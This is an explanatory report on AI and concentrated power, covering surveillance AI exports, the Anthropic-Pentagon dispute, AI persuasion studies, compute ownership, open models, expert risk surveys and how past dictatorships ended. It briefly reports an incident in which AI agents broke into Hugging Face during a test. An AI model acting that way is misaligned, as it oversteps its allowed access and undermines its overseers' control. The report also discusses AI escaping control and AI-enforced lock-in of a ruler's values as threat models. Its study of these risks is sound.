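*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021, of which China made 250 and the United States 215. Compared with its sales of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such pattern.

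The timing of imports suggests that some governments wanted surveillance AI to help control unrest. In years when unrest was one standard deviation higher, autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China. The researchers found no such response in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States. China's arms sales followed a similar pattern, but its sales of other advanced technologies did not.

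The study provides much less evidence about the effects of the imports. Elections became less fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the technology caused this. A government that has decided to increase its control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Only one of 21 countries with high imports during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 with low imports. With so few countries, the difference could easily be due to chance.

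*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) estimates the effects of 153 projects by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. It uses countries without such projects to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without them. In autocracies, the projects increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, online filtering and the punishment of people for what they wrote online. The study found none of these effects in democracies. It attributes the difference to democracies' courts, legislatures, independent media and civil society groups, which make abuse harder, and to elected leaders having more reason to use the equipment for economic growth.

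This is some of the best evidence for the view that ordinary institutions can handle powerful technology, since one company's equipment had different effects under different governments. But individual abuses may not show up in an average, and much of what Huawei sold was network equipment rather than AI. Unlike the export study, this one found that a country's type of government didn't influence whether it received the technology. The two studies cover different products, so both findings could be right.

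Carrozza and colleagues are most worried about countries between the two groups. China built its surveillance system over decades and could rely on neighbourhood committees and local officials to watch people in person. A government without such a network can now buy important parts of the system ready-made. In Africa, governments have often used cameras sold for public safety to monitor opponents and activists, according to research reported by the South China Morning Post.

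### Similar systems in democracies and autocracies

Established democracies use some of the same technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, following each from the first idea to its current use through official documents, technical audits, journalism and human rights reports.

| System | Where | Official purpose | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|
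| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates to help solve crimes | Police must record why they search the data, but often give vague reasons |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Officers have wide freedom to decide when use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often |
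| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Identifying suspected militants | About 10 percent of identifications were wrong, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Finding security threats | It combines medical, location and other data on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Police used it to detain protesters |

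Sania and colleagues found that democracies and autocracies both had linked databases, gaps in the law and safeguards that staff ignored. They had expected the features that help a government repress people to differ greatly between the two.

Repression did not depend on accurate AI either. The Xinjiang platform collects data with advanced cameras, but investigators found that it used simple rules to decide whom to detain. People could come under suspicion because of a facial expression. An inaccurate system may miss some dissidents, but it can frighten everyone else because nobody knows what it will flag.

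This comparison counts against the idea that these dangers are mainly technical failures. Better accuracy in a system like Lavender could save innocent lives if the people using it wanted to spare them. The Israeli military says its analysts verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. In Moscow, accuracy was part of the danger. By 2022 police had used Sfera to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and former protesters said that officers arrested them ahead of big holidays, before they had done anything. In Xinjiang the authorities were targeting an ethnic group, so fewer mistakes about individuals would not have ended the repression. The Uyghurs also had little power to hold the government accountable for its mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that false alarms will restrain a regime.

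But the study can't show that the type of government makes no difference. It covers only six systems and examines features that enable repression, leaving those that prevent it for later work. Its cases suggest that institutions matter. Amsterdam let outsiders evaluate SlimmeCheck, published the results and scrapped the system after it performed worse than the existing method. The Moscow metro's cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin after his one-man demonstration in 2019. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court's authority, and Moscow has kept expanding Sfera.

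During mass youth protests in India over leaked exam papers, police used facial recognition from vans to scan the crowds and check faces against their databases. Activists have challenged this in the Delhi High Court, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over whether an AI company could limit how the government used its product. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said that it did not intend to do either of the things Anthropic had refused to allow, and that a private company should not dictate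 to the military.

Anthropic would not give way. In late February, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled the dispute.

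Anthropic's two limits addressed different dangers. The company argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which is a worry about accidents. Its objection to mass surveillance would apply even if Claude never made a mistake, because AI can combine scattered records, many of them legally for sale, into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Both sides could appeal to democracy. Voters elect the president but not Anthropic, so it is reasonable to object to a company deciding what an army may do. But a government that can ruin a supplier for refusing has removed one of the checks on its own power, and "any lawful purpose" offers little protection where the law does not yet address what the technology can do. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power. It also suggests that one company's refusal is a weak check when a rival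 is ready to replace it.

### Can AI change people's minds?

A government or company might not need to watch people so closely if it could persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

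Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of humans. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money to charity.

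The AI systems won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, which also found that facts and evidence drove much of AI's persuasive power, with mixed results on how much it helps to tailor a message to the listener.

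Outside an experiment, people can close the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured these opinions right after the conversation, when the arguments were fresh.

If AI persuades mainly by producing many arguments, a chatbot that had to hide its purpose would probably lose much of its advantage. This slightly eases the fear that a company could quietly change its users' opinions by slanting its AI's advice. But the experiments tested short conversations rather than months of slanted advice, and even a small effect could decide a close election if the advice reached millions of voters.

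Open persuasion is easier to notice and answer. If two parties have equally good AI, each can reply to the other, and voters may hear more arguments from both. The danger is greater where only one side has the best systems or the government decides which ones people may use. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that access to the most powerful AI could then matter more than having the stronger case.

### Can citizens use AI to check the powerful?

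Page argues that AI could also shift power towards citizens by giving them easy access to expert knowledge. A voter could ask an AI agent whether a minister's claim is true and whether the minister said the opposite last year. Politicians who expected such checks might make fewer dubious claims.

An experiment that Page cites provides some evidence for the first part of this argument. Among about 3,000 people, those who used AI to look into political questions became better informed and better at telling true statements from false ones. But people who used an ordinary internet search gained about as much, so the experiment gives no reason to think AI made voters much harder to fool than search engines already had.

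AI may help more with work that few citizens have time to do. In 2016, Brazilian activists started *Operação Serenata de Amor*, which used software called Rosie to examine the expenses of members of parliament. Rosie flagged suspicious claims, and the activists published them. The Human Rights Foundation is trying to give activists similar help through open-source AI agents, including some they can run on their own computers to keep their requests private.

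Page says this hopeful picture depends on AI systems serving the people who use them, with AI companies having little influence over the answers. It also depends on someone being able to act on what citizens find. A police officer who gets a match from a camera can make an arrest the same day, whereas Rosie could only flag a politician's expenses, and an official, a court or the voters had to act.

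## Is control of AI concentrating or spreading?

Activists who want to use AI to check politicians' expenses need a capable model and computers to run it on. Police forces, ministries and companies need the same things, and whoever supplies the models and computers gains some power over everyone else. A few owners could gain control of the chips, the data centres that hold them, the most capable models, or the organisations that put those models to work. The trends so far are mixed. Five companies own a growing share of the world's computing power, but abilities once limited to the best models become cheap and widely available within months.

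### Who owns the computing power?

The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100 equivalent, the amount one Nvidia H100 chip provides. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million of them, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that data centres held about 20 million AI chips of all kinds by mid-2026, and that the total could reach about 200 million by the end of 2028.

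Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated as the total has grown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The data miss some owners, so the exact shares are uncertain. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue.

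Google owns the most AI computing power, about a quarter of all that has been sold since 2022, and three quarters of its share comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that shipments of these chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The chips weaken Nvidia's hold on chip design, but they mainly benefit Google, which already owns the most computing power. China is far behind. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

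The companies that train the best-known models don't always own the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Estimated use (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
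| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Together they used about 6.1 million, roughly 40 percent of the world total. Epoch AI expects that share could grow a lot within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the world. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

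Renting computing power divides control, since a cloud company could refuse to serve a developer that abused its power. But cloud companies and the developers who rent from them are often business partners. In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 AI partnerships and investments involving the same few companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The deals required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and the staff warned that this could make it harder for the developers to switch suppliers. Neither inquiry blocked a partnership.

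SpaceX now also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, which compete with it in AI. This could weaken Davidson's argument that two independent companies could expose each other's secret loyalties, because a company may hesitate to accuse a rival that can switch off the computers it rents.

### How close are the leading models?

No company is far ahead in the models it has released. Arena is a website where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic led with a rating of 1,503, and xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 22 points of it, according to Stanford HAI (2026). The ratings work like those in chess, so a 22-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53 percent of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was 79 points behind, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer over DeepSeek's about 61 percent of the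 time. But votes on everyday questions are a poor guide to performance on the hardest tasks, where a small difference could matter more to someone seeking power.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best proprietary models by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the date a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

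Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, but six to seven months for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers can prepare for the public ones.

All these figures compare open models with products on sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their staff are further ahead of the public than the figures show.

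### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

Falling prices are the strongest force spreading control of AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

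The price of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Estimates vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found declines of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. Test scores also leave out the cost of checking an AI system's work, which may fall more slowly.

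Prices can fall this quickly only for existing AI abilities, and building new ones costs more each year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Fewer and fewer organisations can therefore afford to develop the next generation of AI, even as existing AI spreads to almost everyone.

### The same model, a thousand times more copies

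Even if everyone had the same model, some could run more copies of it than others. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Whoever controls the chips decides what those agents work on.

Suppose a ministry and a newspaper download the same open-weight model. The newspaper can afford to run 100 copies and the ministry 100,000. If each copy can read 100 people's messages a day, the ministry can read 10 million people's messages a day. If somebody leaks 10 million ministry files to the newspaper, its copies will need 1,000 days to read them at 100 files each per day.

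The ministry and the newspaper might also try to break into each other's computers. If each copy has a one in 100,000 chance per day of finding a way in, the ministry has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding each day (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰), and the newspaper has about a 0.1 percent chance.

Now suppose the cost of running the model falls 13-fold and both keep spending the same amount. The newspaper can run 1,300 copies and read the files in 77 days. But the ministry can run 1.3 million, so it keeps its thousandfold advantage in any contest between them. Cheaper AI helps weaker groups most with jobs of a fixed size, such as reading a leak or preparing a legal case.

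Some jobs also can't be fully divided among many copies. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can do it more than ten times as fast as one copy. The newspaper's original 100 copies would already be 9.2 times as fast, so the ministry's extra 99,900 would add very little. And one true story may be enough to bring down a minister. A huge number of copies is most useful for surveillance, because watching one person seldom depends on the result of watching another.

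A thousandfold difference in computing power is realistic, since a thousandth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would be about 1,700 H100s, a large cluster for a university.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Computing power gives its owner little control over society if other people are slow to adopt what it produces. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep under control, and because they expect its effects on society to take decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

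In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to change how they work. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines, retrain workers and reorganise the work. They see the same delay in AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars, for example, needed two decades of careful testing on real roads.

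Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they think a capable system gains power only if people give it access to money, machines and decisions, and that people can limit this access. Companies can audit AI systems, monitor them, restrict their permissions and install automatic shut-offs. They expect more and more human work to consist of such supervision, and they expect markets to encourage it, because badly controlled AI would make too many costly mistakes.

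On this view, developers and regulators can handle most accidents much as they do in other industries, and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is a speculative risk. But Narayanan and Kapoor also list inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance and authoritarianism among the dangers that become "far more important" than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. Those dangers come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, with AI "merely serving as an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society".

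If machines remain tools, their owners still hold power, so Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about superintelligence does not support the idea that accidents are the only danger. They describe an accident in which one company's AI agent controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale, and they say the concentration of power is the bigger problem in that case. They would respond by strengthening the free press, competition and other protections that help a society withstand shocks.

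### What slow adoption leaves out

The history of earlier technologies is good evidence about how long organisations take to change but weaker evidence about where the change will end, because a gradual change can still be unprecedented. Electricity took decades to transform factories, but it never did the managers' thinking, and nobody could have used it to replace a ministry's staff.

Slow adoption can also be uneven, and the unevenness matters most for concentrated power. If most organisations barely use AI while a few laboratories, companies and security services use it heavily, average use will look reassuringly low even as the gap widens. An autocrat can also ignore the rules that delay AI in hospitals and courts. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. That is reasonable, but armies are central to the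 argument about coups.

They also doubt that AI will surpass people who use AI, except in a few tasks such as chess where speed is decisive. In chess, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone for some years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but eventually the people had nothing to add. If the same happened in planning or law, people might keep the formal right to overrule a machine without being able to tell when they should.

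### How have its predictions fared?

The prediction of slow adoption has held up well. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve staff found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs and productivity still appeared small. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and even the two most capable fell short of the standard it expects of employees.

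Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations about the limits of AI's abilities look weaker. Satariano and colleagues report that in May 2026 AI solved a mathematical problem that had stumped experts for 80 years, so people had not been close to the limit of what was possible. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten professional canvassers at raising donations in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. That doesn't settle the question of persuasion, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity willingly. On forecasting, the Forecasting Research Institute had found by spring 2026 that language models beat the typical member of the public but still trailed the best human forecasters.

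The break-in at Hugging Face counts against their confidence that companies will keep capable systems under control for commercial reasons. They expected a system that broke the law to carry out its instructions to fail its early tests, and its makers to then shut it down and redesign it. In this case, the break-in happened during an early test. But OpenAI could still stop the agents, which had gained no lasting power, so the incident doesn't refute the larger claim that people can limit what AI controls.

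In a later conference speech, transcribed in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework is correct unless there is some break with the past, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. He acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, but doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. However, power could concentrate well before most people lost their jobs if a laboratory automated its own research and pulled ahead of its rivals.

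### The case for open models

LeCun wants open models to give people a choice of AI systems, much as a varied press gives them a choice of political views. In the UN keynote that Belshaw transcribed, he argued that people need this choice because every AI system is biased. Most countries can't build a leading model alone, so he proposes Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world would train a shared model on their own computers, exchanging its parameters but not their data. Anyone could then adapt the result to their own language or values. He likened restricting AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the 15th century.

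Open weights take some power away from a model's maker. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the maker raises its prices, changes its policies or goes out of business. Researchers can examine the model, and competitors can offer it more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open releases, though cautiously, because they accept that such releases might make a superintelligence harder to control.

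LeCun expects open AI models to prevail over proprietary ones, as open software did on the internet. In the late 1990s, companies such as Sun Microsystems sold the proprietary systems that ran many websites, and free software such as Linux later replaced those systems. But Google and Amazon ran their own services on Linux and became much more powerful than Sun had been. Free software ended the vendors' control over the software but left a few companies with the data centres and the customers, and open models could do the same.

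The supply of open models is also concentrated. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten important releases since the start of 2025, and Chinese companies made nine of them. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 153.6 million times in February 2026, more than the models of the next eight competitors combined, according to the newsletter Technically. A company can stop publishing new weights, though it can't take back those it has already published. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

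### Autocrats can download them too

A dictator can use the same open model as a hospital. His engineers can retrain it to stop refusing to identify dissidents, and no company can cut off his access or see what he asks. Open models can also help a government break into its opponents' computers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

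How much an autocrat gains from the release of a model depends on the AI he already has. China's government gains little when the model was built by a Chinese company. A small dictatorship with no AI industry gains far more, because it would otherwise need a foreign supplier that might refuse its requests, as Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's. The dictatorship's opponents also gain, since they can run the model privately on their own computers. But the government can run many more copies, and it has police who can act on the results.

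Open weights are therefore a better defence against a company that wants to control what people read than against a government that already controls the police. Restricting open weights would leave the best AI to fewer companies and governments, which is also dangerous. Even after a capable model is public, outsiders can limit how widely a small dictatorship uses it by refusing to sell the regime chips.

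## How likely is extreme concentration, and could it be reversed?

Trends in chips, prices and open models differ in whether they favor concentration, so they don't yield a probability that a few people will end up with nearly all the power. History doesn't yield one either, because nobody has ever ruled the world. The available estimates are people's judgments, and they depend heavily on the exact question asked.

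### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

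For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly serious damage to things without a price, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

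| Risk | Closest type | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Accident or misuse | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Structural or misuse | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | Accident | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | Accident | 12.8% | 5–10% |

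The order of the rows means little, because the 95 percent interval for power centralization runs from 12 to 25 percent and its average severity, 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 5, is almost the same as the highest score of 3.49. But these experts clearly see serious dangers besides accidents. When all of them chose their top three concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

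The experts also expected practical measures to reduce the risk from power centralization less than some other risks. They estimated that the measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but from power centralization by only about two fifths. One expert thought this was because the organisations building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical fixes alone can't easily change.

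The 18 percent covers the unfair distribution of benefits as well as dictatorship, so an expert who expected AI to make the rich much richer could rate it highly. The $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so a monopoly that overcharged its customers by that much would count alongside the end of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be classed with 100 million deaths rather than one million. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced much lower estimates, of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

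The panel probably leans towards worry as well. Some of the experts volunteered, all the experts rated their own fields, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The survey therefore suggests that specialists take concentrated power as seriously as technical dangers, but it is weaker evidence of how likely either is.

### Could fewer than 25 people end up in control?

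*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 post in Forethought's newsletter by nonplus (the author's LessWrong username), uses a much stricter definition, in which fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. It puts the chance of this at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment.

Heads of government play a part in more than half of the total. The two most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that depend on a company leader alone add up to about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

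This estimate directly challenges the engineering view because it assumes that engineers have solved alignment. Even then, it gives almost a one in four chance that a group small enough to fit in a classroom controls everyone else.

The 23 percent estimate also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. If superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving, and alignment a 50 percent chance of being solved if it does, the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9 percent. With 90 percent for both, it is about 19 percent, and with 50 and 30 percent, it is about 3 percent. These figures leave out concentration that happens without superintelligence and futures where the machines escape control. Christiano (2026) worries about those futures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, and he thinks the risk of them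 would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

The limit of 25 people also excludes domination by larger groups, such as a ruling party of 500 or an oligarchy of 1,000 shareholders. The autocratic route, however, could begin without anyone overthrowing a democracy, since almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours. But no country produces more than a quarter of the world's output, so an autocrat would have to pull far ahead of other countries to control the whole future.

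nonplus gives wide ranges and says that the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. A model like that can keep a forecaster consistent, but it adds no evidence. It can also magnify small differences in judgment. Suppose, as an invented example, that a ruler has to clear four obstacles and has a 70 percent chance at each. The chance of clearing all four is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. At 60 percent each it would be 13 percent, and at 80 percent it would be 41. Two careful people could easily disagree by that much about each obstacle, so 23 percent is a reason to take the possibility seriously and not much more precise than that.

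### Which premises divide people?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used a group of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI and break down the argument for each into facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists to find where their arguments differed. On existential risk, 82 percent of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions, compared with 37 percent on jobs. The two sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts.

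LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people can't control superintelligence permanently, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun's view also bears on concentrated power, because he expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody gains a lasting decisive advantage.

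Anyone who accepts that premise should find 23 percent far too high. The evidence so far partly supports the premise, since the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best model on sale. But a state with a thousand times more chips than others would keep its advantage even if everyone had the same model. A three-month lead would also matter much more if AI began to improve itself as quickly as Davidson thinks possible. If the gap between the leaders and everyone else stayed small after a laboratory automated its research, that would be strong evidence for LeCun's view.

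Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio form another pair. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will concentrate and whether displaced workers will recover without help from policy. Koçak and colleagues think evidence could settle those two questions, but not the pair's differences over values, such as whether the transition is worth the loss of stability.

Values may matter more in the argument about power than in the one about extinction, because both sides want to avoid extinction. People who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about a kind ruler whom nobody can remove, as Pettit and Carter would. The study may also miss some disagreement over values, because speakers left 42.5 percent of their value premises unstated and the language models had to infer them.

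### How past dictatorships ended

These figures do not show how long concentrated power would last. Many dictators have eventually lost power, usually to people close to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassination 20, and foreign intervention 16. Many of the coups installed another dictator, so rulers fall much more often than power returns to the public.

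The economist Bryan Caplan asked in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) why the totalitarian regimes of the 20th century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less extreme after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed. Caplan also pointed to richer and freer countries, which showed both subjects and officials what they were missing.

*extreme power concentration a map and research directions* predicts that AI could produce states more stable and totalitarian than any before. That depends on how many of the things that ended past regimes AI would prevent.

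A ruler's death changes policy more often than it ends a dictatorship. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that when rulers died in office between 1946 and 2014, their regimes survived in 92 percent of 79 cases. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors ordered the release of more than a million prisoners. In Spain, General Franco chose Juan Carlos as his heir, and the king then helped to dismantle Franco's regime.

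Caplan feared that medicine might let a dictator live much longer. AI could preserve a ruler's goals even after he died. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain that a regime could store AI systems that hold its founder's values, keep copies in many places, and compare them regularly to find and repair any that had changed. When something unforeseen happened, officials could ask an unaltered copy what the founder would have wanted. The paper argues that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, provided that alignment works and no outside force disrupts it. Franco could choose an heir but not control what he did next, and this method would remove that uncertainty.

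**Elite splits and revolt.** In Portugal in 1974, officers tired of fighting colonial wars overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than 40 years. In Romania in December 1989, crowds brought down Nicolae Ceaușescu once the army had changed sides. Elite splits and revolts both depend on armed people who stop obeying, so obedient machines would prevent both. This would be the largest change from the past, because coups account for two thirds of Svolik's cases. AI could also watch the few generals and ministers a ruler still needed. Members of a ruling group of 25 could still quarrel, but if each controlled part of an automated army, they might fight a war in which nobody else had a say.

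**War and foreign pressure.** Tanzanian troops drove out Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979, and Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia the same year. AI would protect a regime from invasion only if it gave that regime a large military lead. Caplan thought the survival of independent countries mattered more than almost anything else. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and 25 percent if only one remained. These are guesses too, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how much his worry depends on there being no other countries. AI makes that more plausible if one state or company can outgrow all the others, and much less so if several keep pace.

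**Economic failure.** The Soviet leadership began its reforms in the 1980s partly because the economy was falling behind the West's. A state that ran its economy with AI would depend less on educated people who might think for themselves, and could perhaps grow quickly while staying closed. Poverty has also been a weak check on rulers. North Korea's ruling family stayed in power through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

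### Long-lasting or permanent?

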